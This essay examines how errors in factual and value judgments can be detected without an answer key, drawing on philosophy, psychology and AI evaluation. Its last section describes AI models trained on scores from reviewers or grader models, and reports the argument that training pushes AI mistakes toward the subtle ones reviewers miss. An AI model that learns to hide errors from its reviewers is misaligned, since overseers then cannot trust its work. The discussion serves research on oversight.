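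Suppose two toxicologists have read the same reports and both think it 99% likely that a drug is safe. One thinks a false assurance would be 49 times as bad as a needless ban, so she needs 98% and declares the drug safe. Her colleague thinks it would be 999 times as bad, so needs 99.9% and says nobody has shown the drug to be safe. They have the same beliefs about the drug but differ about how to compare a poisoned patient with one who goes without treatment. People listening to them would probably think they disagree about chemistry and ask for more experiments. So disputes that seem to be about facts sometimes come down to disputes about values.

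Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report that the drug is 99% likely to be safe, and let doctors and patients decide whether to use it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and held that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. That seems right, but a toxicologist who reports the probability leaves more of the value judgment to her readers than if she calls the drug safe, because they can decide for themselves how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey's advice works well when readers can use a probability, but less well for a pharmacist who has to either stock the drug or discard it.

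Rudner's argument also concerns only what people should accept, not what is true. Whether the bottle contains a lethal amount of poison doesn't depend on how much anyone minds being wrong about it. If the drug kills people, both toxicologists will have to revise their 99% estimates, and neither will need to change her values to do so.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that many ordinary words can't be sorted into factual and evaluative ones. Philosophers call the concepts these words express "thick". If a mother asks what her child's teacher is like and somebody answers "He is very cruel", the answer criticises him both as a teacher and as a man. But a historian who writes that a king's cruelties provoked several rebellions is using the word to help explain what happened.

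People who want to keep facts and values apart have replied that "cruel" both describes an act as causing deep suffering and expresses disapproval of it, so that removing the disapproval would leave a plain fact. Putnam answered that nobody can say what the plain fact is. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be very cruel, even if she never feels any obvious pain. To tell which acts are cruel, a person has to understand, at least in imagination, the point of view from which they are bad.

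The English philosopher R. M. Hare used a different example to argue that description and evaluation can be separated. A boy in a classroom spits in another boy's face, and the other boy quietly hits him. When the teacher hears about the spitting, she calls it rude. The boy who was spat on later tells the other with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare concluded that one can agree that an act is rude without thinking any worse of it. Putnam replied that the remark has a point only because rudeness normally counts against an act. That is why it is worth saying that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

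If Putnam is right, people can't always settle the facts before the values. In the town with slaves, an abolitionist says that a master is cruel, and the master's friends say that he is strict. They may agree about how many lashes a slave received, the reason for them and how long he took to recover. It isn't clear whether they still disagree in their beliefs about what the master is like or in their attitudes to him, and Putnam would say that they disagree in both.

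But townspeople who disagree about whether a master was cruel can still stop using that word and list what he did. If they agree on the list and still disagree about something, counting lashes won't settle it. Words like "cruel" that both describe and evaluate are hard to classify, but asking how many lashes there were is still different from asking whether liberty matters more than equality. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, describes Putnam's target as a sharp distinction between value judgments and matters of fact, and people can reject that while still accepting a less sharp distinction.

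Like Railton, Putnam argued that science depends on values, such as the coherence and simplicity by which scientists choose between theories. Nobody can check these standards without relying on them, but Putnam did not take this as a reason to distrust science. He agreed that they serve a different purpose from ethical values, and this difference matters for detecting errors. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both prefer simple explanations, so they can test the pump water together and accept the result, but they don't share the values they would need to test each other's opinion of slavery.

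### A verdict from facts and a rule

Once people agree on a rule, the verdict should follow logically from the facts. If a building forbids large dogs and Rex is a large dog, then Rex breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people's verdicts match the ones that follow from their factual answers.

They invented four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. According to the University of Toronto, where some of the researchers work, the features in the dog code were being large, badly groomed or aggressive. For each code the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or short texts, and recruited people online to judge them in one of two ways:

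- in the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a person had said yes to any of them;
- in the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer.

Twenty people judged each item in each condition. The descriptive method produced more violations under all four codes, whereas the two methods should have given the same results if a verdict were simply a fact plus a rule. The average share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The gap was larger for contentious items, on which people in the descriptive condition had often disagreed. The two methods gave significantly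 different results for 63% of the contentious meals.

People in the normative condition were less likely to say that a dog was large in the first place, rather than accepting that it was large and then excusing it. People reported 11 of the 12 features in the four codes less often when they were judging violations.

The researchers ruled out several explanations. One was that people in the descriptive condition lacked context, since a skirt that looks normal at a party may look short in an office. When the researchers told another group what setting to have in mind, its answers still differed from the normative ones. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it violated the code, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

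The same gap appeared in machine-learning models, which learn to classify items from labelled examples. The researchers trained some models on the descriptive labels and others on the normative ones, then compared their predictions with people's direct judgments of new items. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often classified items as violations when people did not. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding between half and 95% of the training data.

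Balagopalan and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles Rudner's argument. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large in a survey has only misdescribed a picture, but someone who wrongly says that the dog breaks the rules may harm its owner. Suppose a woman thinks it 60% likely that Rex counts as large. If she minds both kinds of mistake equally, she needs to be more than 50% sure, so she says he is large. If she thinks it twice as bad to accuse an innocent owner as to miss a guilty one, she needs to be more than 67% sure, so she says he isn't, even though her opinion of Rex is the same. The researchers offer this only as one interpretation, and their experiments didn't measure how much people minded each kind of mistake.

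The results don't show a flaw in the logic. If Rex is large and the building forbids large dogs, he breaks the rule. But "large" has no exact boundary, so somebody has to decide whether Rex counts, and people decide differently when an owner might suffer for it. The results also don't show that the direct judgments were better. The researchers treat these as the target because they want to reproduce human judgment, but the people who made them could have been too lenient, as a neighbour with a small child might well think.

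If the difference comes from vague words, it should shrink as the words become more exact. If the building's rule banned dogs over 20 kilograms, anyone with scales would reach the same verdict on Rex. But weighing Rex would not show whether the limit should be 20 kilograms or 30. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how many dog owners should have to move out for the sake of neighbours who are afraid of dogs.

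## Detecting errors without an answer key

To score judges directly, people need an answer key, a set of questions with already established correct answers. Nobody has one for how large a dog a building should allow, and often nobody has one for factual questions either. Without a key, people can still learn something about judges from how often they agree with one another and whether they contradict themselves.

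### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose three doctors examine the same 1,000 X-rays and say whether each shows a broken bone. Half do, but nobody knows which half. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, someone who sees only their answers can work out how accurate each doctor is.

Let a be twice a doctor's accuracy minus 1, so a doctor who guesses has an a of 0 and one who is always right has an a of 1. Let c be the correlation between two doctors' answers. If each doctor is as good with broken bones as with unbroken ones, c is the share of X-rays on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. A doctor who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time are both right on 72% of the X-rays and both wrong on 2%. They agree on 74% and disagree on 26%, so c is 0.48, which is the product of their a values, 0.8 and 0.6. The same rule holds for every pair of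 doctors.

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors 1 and 2** (90% and 80% accurate) | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| **Doctors 1 and 3** (90% and 70% accurate) | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| **Doctors 2 and 3** (80% and 70% accurate) | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

An observer can calculate the three correlations without knowing which bones are broken. Because each correlation is the product of two a values, she has three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for doctor 1 is

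a₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃) = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8.

An a of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%, which is correct. The same calculation gives 80% for doctor 2 and 70% for doctor 3.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove a more general rule that also covers questions where "yes" is right more often than "no". In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene had already published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) describes them as perhaps the first to define the problem. Their procedure starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each judge's error rate against that guess, makes a new guess by weighting the judges' votes according to those rates, and repeats both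 steps until the results settle. According to Parisi and colleagues, it often settles on an answer that isn't the best available, so a poor first guess can spoil the result.

The three-doctor formula needs many X-rays. With 100, the correlation of 0.24 would have a standard error of about 0.10. If it came out at 0.15 and the other two correlations were exact, the formula would put doctor 1's accuracy at slightly more than 100%. With 10,000 X-rays, the standard error would be about 0.01.

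The correlations also can't show whether the doctors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or wrong that often, because making all three a values negative leaves their pairwise products unchanged. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most judges do better than chance, which is safe enough for doctors reading X-rays. Lohmar made a similar assumption about people's answers to moral questions, where it is least safe if a whole town shares a prejudice.

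The formula also can't show that there is any truth for the judges to be right about. If three people from the same town say whether they find each of 1,000 names pretty, their answers will be correlated because they grew up with the same fashions. The formula would turn those correlations into an "accuracy" for each person, but the figure would only measure how closely that person follows the fashion. So if people agree about moral questions exactly as much as the formula predicts for fairly accurate judges, their agreement isn't evidence for moral realism.

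### Judges who share their mistakes

The formula fails completely if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose all three doctors learned from a faulty textbook and misread the same 30% of X-rays. Because they always agree, all three correlations are 1, and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100% instead of 70%. Adding more X-rays, or more doctors who had used the same book, wouldn't help.

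This problem is easy to detect with an answer key. Suppose the hospital picks 20 of the X-rays at random and uses a better scanner to find out which of those bones are broken. The chance that the doctors misread none of the 20 is 0.7²⁰, which is less than 0.1%. If the doctors misread only 3% of the X-rays, a sample of 20 would miss the problem 54% of the time, and the hospital would need to check 152 to bring that below 1%. The hospital also has to choose the X-rays at random, because if it scans only patients with obvious fractures, the doctors may get every one right and still misread the difficult cases.

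Now suppose that three citizens of the town with slaves answer 1,000 moral questions and make the same mistakes on 30% of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the doctors, and their answers alone again don't reveal the mistakes. The hospital could get 20 correct answers from a scanner that doesn't depend on the textbook, but it isn't clear where the town could get 20 correct moral answers. The citizens would mark slavery as permissible if they wrote the key themselves, and they would dismiss an abolitionist's key as only his opinion. This is a disadvantage for value judgments, though some factual questions share it. For example, three historians who all think Tiro ate bread also have no independent way to check.

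When only some judges share their mistakes, their answers may reveal it. Suppose doctors 1 and 2 work independently, as before, and two other doctors follow the textbook, which is right 70% of the time. Applying the formula to doctors 1 and 2 and one of the textbook doctors gives 90% for doctor 1. Applying it to doctor 1 and both textbook doctors gives 66%. Doctor 1 can't have two accuracies on the same X-rays, so the assumption of unrelated mistakes must be false. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses a similar comparison to test computer programs that sort items into two classes. It solves for every trio in a group of four programs and reports that this can detect programs whose mistakes are related.

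But the observer can't tell from the answers which doctors share the mistakes. The answers would be the same if the textbook were always right and doctors 1 and 2 were often wrong together.

| | If the textbook is right 70% of the time | If the textbook is always right |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1's accuracy** | 90% | 66% |
| **Doctor 2's accuracy** | 80% | 62% |
| **Accuracy of the other two doctors** | 70% | 100% |
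| **Who shares mistakes?** | The two who use the textbook | Doctors 1 and 2 |

Parisi and colleagues consider what they call a cartel, a group of judges who all aim at the same wrong answers. They show that a cartel leaves a detectable pattern in the correlations, and that their way of combining answers resists its influence better than majority voting does. However, they assume the cartel is small. In the town with slaves, most citizens share the mistake, so the few abolitionists who have read the same pamphlets would look like the cartel. Judges from other societies would help only if those societies hadn't made the same mistake for the same reason, and Street's argument about evolution gives one reason they might have.

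### Contradictory probabilities and preferences

A judge's answers can also reveal an error by contradicting each other. If a doctor says that a patient's only injury is a broken left wrist and later says that both his wrists are sound, one of her answers must be wrong, whatever the X-ray shows. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) uses both logical relations between questions and agreement between judges to estimate how often the judges are wrong.

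Forecasts can contradict one another too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. Her total Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she had said 50% to both, it would have been 0.50 either way. So she can tell, without knowing whether it will rain, that 50% for both would have scored better.

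Checking whether estimates are consistent can expose errors that waiting for the outcome would not. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was very little evidence about whether such small probabilities were accurate, whereas comparing the estimates showed at once that they couldn't both be right.

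Value judgments can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and three patients who need it. The doctor thinks Adam should have it rather than Beth because he is younger, Beth rather than Carl because she is sicker, and Carl rather than Adam because he has waited longer. If she has promised the kidney to Carl, by her own judgments she should give it to Beth instead, then to Adam, and then to Carl again. A trader can exploit preferences like these when they are about things people can buy. If a woman ranks three paintings in a circle like this and will pay £1 for each swap she prefers, the trader can sell her three swaps that leave her with her original painting and £3 less.

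A cycle like this suggests that at least one of the doctor's three judgments is wrong, but it doesn't show which. She might have been right about age and illness but given too much weight to waiting. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, question whether any of the judgments has to be wrong. He argues that "better than" may not work like "taller than", because different considerations may matter when we compare different pairs. Most philosophers find this hard to accept, but the question doesn't arise for inconsistent probabilities, where arithmetic alone shows that there is a mistake.

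### The effects of wording and order

People also contradict themselves when their answer to a question changes with its wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

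Each person saw only one version, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people, and perhaps as many as 94%, would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. This range comes from the same reasoning as the limits on how many patients a drug harms. If one programme is better than the other, about half the participants chose the worse one, whichever it is. If the certain programme is better, 28% of the first group and 78% of the second were wrong, an average of 53%. If the gamble is better, the figures are 72% and 22%, an average of 47%.

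One could resist this conclusion by saying that the programmes are equally good. Then nobody chose a worse one, but many people still let the wording decide. Some psychologists have also objected that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If so, the descriptions aren't equivalent, and it makes sense to choose the programme under the first and reject it under the second. So before researchers treat two answers as a contradiction, they have to make sure that people understood the two questions as equivalent.

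Tversky and Kahneman compared framing to visual perspective, which can make a nearby hill look higher than a distant mountain. A surveyor can find out which view was misleading by measuring the hill and the mountain, but the disease problem has nothing similar to measure. A person who notices that she has answered it in two ways knows that she should change one answer, but not whether she was too cautious when she thought about the people saved or too reckless when she thought about the people who would die.

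Factual estimates are also easy to influence. In an earlier experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Because the medians were 20 points apart, anyone could have worked out, without knowing the answer, that at least one was wrong by 10 points or more. A reference book would then have shown which group was closer.

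Philosophers might hope that training protects them from such effects. The trolley problem is one of the cases they know best. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. The order in which people see the cases shouldn't affect their opinion of either, but someone who has just condemned the push may be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley.

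Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups on cases of this kind. The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree, and it substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Philosophers often use principles to correct judgments about cases. If the principle someone endorses depends on which case they read first, it can't do much to check those judgments.

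*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested philosophers on the trolley problem and a version of the disease problem. The order and wording of the cases affected philosophers no less than academics from other fields. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case and ways to describe it didn't reduce the effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

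A philosopher could reasonably defend a single pair of answers by saying that she learned something from the earlier case that was relevant to the later one. But if the lesson is the same in either order, philosophers who have read both cases should end up with the same views on average. They didn't, so some of them must have drawn the wrong lesson or missed it. The researchers discovered this without deciding whether it is permissible to push the man. Contradiction can therefore be as good as an experiment on the outcome for detecting that something is wrong with people's value judgments, though it is much less good for showing what they should have thought.

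### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers try to decide what to think by removing contradictions in a systematic way. The American philosopher John Rawls called their goal reflective equilibrium. As Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the method, a person works towards it roughly as follows:

1. She collects her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain or lose.
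2. She looks for general principles that would explain them.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up or revises whichever seems less credible to her.
4. She does the same with rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics.
5. She continues until her judgments and principles agree.

Rawls and his followers call this wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person makes only minor changes to the judgments she started with, while in the wide version she may abandon many of them. Rawls doubted, however, that anyone could consider every principle and argument.

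For someone who thinks that people should always act to save the most lives, the footbridge case creates a conflict between her principle and her judgment that pushing the man is wrong. She could restrict the principle, for example by adding that nobody may use a person's body as a tool without his consent, or she could keep it and decide that pushing him is right. The philosopher Peter Singer gave a reason for the second choice. He suggested that people recoil from the push because their ancestors often faced violence at close quarters, whereas diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He saw no moral importance in this difference. Singer meant this as an objection to relying on considered judgments, but Knight points out that a person seeking wide equilibrium can take his theory into account and revise her judgment about the footbridge.

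The philosopher Norman Daniels added a condition similar to requiring an independent check. A background theory gives extra support to a moral principle only if it rests on different judgments from those that already support the principle. Suppose a man thinks that nobody should be very badly off, and accepts a principle of justice that says so. He then defends the principle with the theory that people are never responsible for their choices, but he believes the theory only because of that same judgment. The theory adds no support, just as a second engineer adds none if he got his figures from the first. If he had instead come to doubt responsibility by studying the brain, the theory would give the principle some new support.

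Knight says that people can also learn about order and framing effects from psychology and allow for them. This is sensible advice, but it may be hard to follow alone, since the philosophers who waited and considered other descriptions were still affected. Two philosophers who read the cases in opposite orders could compare their answers and at least find out where order had made a difference.

Even complete success would leave a more basic problem. McGrath and another American philosopher, Thomas Kelly, asked in 2010 what the method implies for someone who starts with the firm judgment that people are morally required to kill at random. If he is calm and well informed, with nothing to gain, his judgment counts as a considered one. He can then reach equilibrium by adjusting everything else to fit it, and he will have no contradictions left to find even though he is horribly wrong.

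Defenders reply that such a person would have to consider every argument against random killing, and that few people could keep the belief after doing so. They also compare him to a scientist so committed to creationism that she reaches absurd conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure, and note that nobody blames the procedure for her conclusions. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon adds that reaching equilibrium doesn't by itself justify anyone's principles. When two people reach different equilibria, they should find where their views parted and ask who made the better decision there.

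These replies make the method easier to defend, but they also imply that consistency isn't enough. To answer Scanlon's question about who made the better decision, people have to use their own value judgments, which may be the source of the problem. The random killer would say that the rest of us went wrong at the point where we rejected random killing.

Factual beliefs can also be consistent but false. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of rain and a 99% chance of no rain every day is consistent, but in a wet town her forecasts will be very inaccurate. However, she will soon see rainy days that don't fit her beliefs, and she can't choose when they happen. A man with consistent but terrible values may never encounter comparable evidence against them.

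### Whether truths about value fit together

Looking for contradictions reliably reveals errors only if truths don't conflict with each other. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this assumption is much safer for facts than for values. He was responding to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested that AI systems could correct errors in their training text because true statements are connected and lies don't fit with them.

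Factual truths are consistent with one another and also support one another. Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose we know that there is exactly one x, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. We can then infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. If somebody mistakenly writes that it is, the statement will contradict what we already know.

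A detective uses the same feature of facts when several witnesses have agreed on a false story. However consistent it is, the story will probably conflict eventually with something he has established independently, such as the time on a train ticket. He can then reconsider everything else they told him. But this depends on his having such evidence. If he accepts one of their lies as certain, he may reject true statements that conflict with it, and each rejection may lead to others.

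Value pluralists think that truths about value don't fit together in this way. Queloz divides their view into four claims. There are several basic values, none of which reduces to another. Some are incompatible, so people can't have all of one without losing some of another. Values often have no common scale, so nobody can calculate how much liberty a given amount of equality is worth. Truths about values therefore needn't form a consistent system.

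People can sometimes compare values even without a common scale for measuring them. A man deciding whether to tell his dying friend a painful truth or spare her feelings may have good reasons to put kindness before honesty. He has to judge which matters more in this case, and the judgment may not carry over to the next.

Pluralists say that this changes what we can infer from a conflict. Suppose a woman believes both that her train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten. She knows that at least one belief is wrong, and when she sees ten on the timetable, she drops the belief that it leaves at nine. Suppose also that she promised her father she would keep the family farm and promised her daughter she would pay for medical school. The price of wheat falls, and she can keep only one promise. She sells the farm. According to the English philosopher Bernard Williams, on whose work Queloz draws,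 the claim she didn't act on doesn't vanish as the belief about the nine o'clock train did. It survives as regret, and may give her a reason to apologise to her father or make it up to him. Williams thought it a "deep error" to suppose that all goods and ideals are compatible.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that truths in science, mathematics and history have to fit into one consistent system, but "our evaluative beliefs are not part of the attempt to describe a ...". If he is right, the woman's two obligations could both be real, and their conflict wouldn't show that she was mistaken about either.

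Followers of Immanuel Kant deny that real obligations can conflict, because they think a person can be obliged to do only what she can do. On this view, since the woman couldn't keep both promises, one of her two obligations was only apparent. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, also deny that real obligations can conflict. They think liberty, honesty and loyalty matter only as far as they affect welfare, so every apparent conflict has an answer in principle, although it may be very hard to calculate. If two acts tie for the most welfare, either is acceptable. If either group is right, people who find a conflict between their final verdicts still know that they have made a mistake.

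Pluralists reply that anyone who thinks values form a tidy system should explain how that happened. People inherited their values from many traditions that developed for different reasons, and it would be surprising if the results fitted together. This is a good argument if values depend on people's attitudes, but it is weaker against a realist, who could attribute the confusion to people's beliefs about value rather than to value itself. Realism doesn't settle the matter either, since a realist can also believe in several independent values that conflict.

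People can't infer from regret alone that a claim they rejected was a real one, because such feelings often survive a correct decision. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible for years, although he broke no obligation. A slaveholder who frees his slaves may feel that he has betrayed the father who left them to him, but his regret is no evidence that he owed it to his father to keep them.

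Some philosophers doubt that even scientific truths form a single system. Nancy Cartwright has argued that science is more like a patchwork, with different models for different areas and no grand theory covering them all. For example, physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid to explain how it splits, but as a set of shells to explain why some nuclei are especially stable. They keep using both models even though the two conflict if taken literally.

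Queloz replies that truths within a single science still fit together well, and that Cartwright's models all describe the same material world. Cartwright herself pictures the sciences as balloons tied to that world. Physicists who picture the nucleus both as a drop and as a set of shells think each picture leaves something out, not that the nucleus is both things. When the two pictures predict different results, physicists can do an experiment. Queloz sees no underlying world that could play this role for values.

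Even if pluralists are right, most of the contradictions that researchers have found in people's value judgments still reveal mistakes. "Selling the farm breaks a promise to my father" and "keeping it breaks a promise to my daughter" can both be true. But in the disease problem, the same number of people live and die under each description, so changing the wording doesn't add a value. Neither does changing the order in which someone reads two trolley cases. And if a city lets one family pay for a place at a better school but refuses another whose case is the same in every relevant way, the conflict between liberty and equality doesn't justify the difference.

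Pluralism does give people an excuse in other cases. A slaveholder who admits that slavery is unjust can say that justice conflicts with order, and that he regrets having to choose order. He then no longer has to resolve the contradiction between his belief in justice and his treatment of the slaves. To answer him, someone has to argue that order isn't worth the injustice, which is the value judgment in dispute.

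Isolated mistakes are even harder to find. In Rescher's grid, a false statement about one column conflicts with what we know about the rows. But if pluralists are right, knowing how to weigh liberty against equality in schools may not help us much in weighing them in hospitals. A city could then weigh them badly in hospitals without contradicting anything it believes about schools.

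## Checking factual and value judgments in AI systems

A city that has weighed liberty against equality badly in its hospitals could ask an AI system for a second opinion, then ask another AI system to check the answer. AI developers often do something similar on a large scale, having one model grade another's answers to open-ended questions against a list of criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) describe this practice as standard. The grader was usually trained on much the same text as the model it grades, so both may make the same mistakes, like engineers who use the same misprinted table.

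### Where the score comes from

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by repeating a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A person, a program or another model scores each answer.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

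For some tasks, the score comes from a mechanical check. If the model has to write a program that sorts lists, a computer can run the program on a few hundred lists and check whether they come out in order. For other tasks, the score comes from people who read two answers and judge which is better. Because people can't read millions of answers, developers often train another model to predict which answer they would pick. Developers can also give a model written principles and have it grade answers using them.

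If the scorer makes mistakes, training can make them harder to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research on AI safety, optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, and 200 of them contain an error. The error is obvious in 150 of them, and reviewers catch 90% of these. It is subtle in the other 50, and reviewers catch 10% of these. They therefore find 140 errors and miss 60. Now suppose the developers train the model on the reviewers' scores until it stops making obvious errors but makes as many subtle ones as before. The reviewers then find only 5 errors and miss 45. Errors appear to have fallen by 96%, but they have fallen by 75%.

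This can happen with errors of fact as well as errors of value. The scores that developers use fit into a grid like the one for human judgments:

| | Mechanical check | Human or model judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual claim** | This program puts all the test lists in order | This report describes forty medical studies accurately |
| **Value judgment** | This summary is better because it keeps to the 200-word limit | The adviser was right to put honesty before kindness |

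The word limit is like the blood-pressure drug, because a word count can be used to judge summaries only after somebody has decided that short ones are better. But some mechanical checks on value judgments don't need an agreed goal. If an AI judge compares two essays and prefers whichever comes first, a program can detect this by swapping their order, even if nobody has decided which essay is better.

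Mechanical checks can also miss factual errors. A sorting program might pass every test and still crash on an empty list if none of the tests included one.

### Mathematics with and without a mechanical check

Mathematical questions have correct answers if any questions do, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a suitable language. But even in mathematics, people often have to rely on judgment. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

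OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For the rest, a mathematician has to read the argument and decide whether it is correct.

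A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on the same work. A reader who counted the manuscripts as three separate successes would therefore have counted one mistake three times. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI reported finding the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae cites a *Scientific American* account that credits experts.

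Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

It is hard to settle whether a result is correct by asking another model. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the release and being told that at least one of the best-known results was "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't follow the proof has no good way to tell whether the result or the criticism was wrong.

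Lean can check whether a formal statement follows from its premises, but a person has to judge whether the statement means what the paper claims. If a theorem begins "for every real number whose square is less than zero", Lean will accept almost any conclusion, because there are no such numbers. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but anyone who trusted the paper because of the code was relying on an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

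Mathematicians may also be unable to check a proof for practical reasons. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outside mathematicians couldn't look for mistakes.

Mathematics still has an advantage over ethics, because mathematicians can learn how reliable their judgment is. Like the hospital that rescans a few of its X-rays, they could read a random sample of the unverified proofs, record which ones they believe, and then check the whole sample in Lean.

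### Experts who missed planted errors

Most factual claims can't be written in Lean. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check long AI-written research reports that combine findings from many papers. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking.

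A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. To make most of these, the researchers took a sentence from a report and planted an error in it, such as a reversed cause and effect or a citation to the wrong study. They modelled the errors on real mistakes by AI systems. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full.

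Without help, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The specialists caught between 64 of these errors, if they accepted all 23 sound claims, and 87, if they wrongly rejected all 23. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the errors, in their own fields and on reports they had chosen.

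The researchers then had an AI system check the same claims. When it disagreed with the specialists, it presented its evidence, and they decided whether to change the verdict. After three rounds with increasingly capable systems, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

In the first round, the specialists corrected 32 of the 40 claims that they had gotten wrong and the AI system had gotten right. They kept the right answer on 19 of the 23 claims where they had been right and the system wrong. The specialists and the system had both been wrong on another 16 claims, and all 16 stayed wrong. The method sends claims back for review when the two disagree, so it tends to miss errors that they share. Huang and colleagues could count these shared errors only because they had an answer key.

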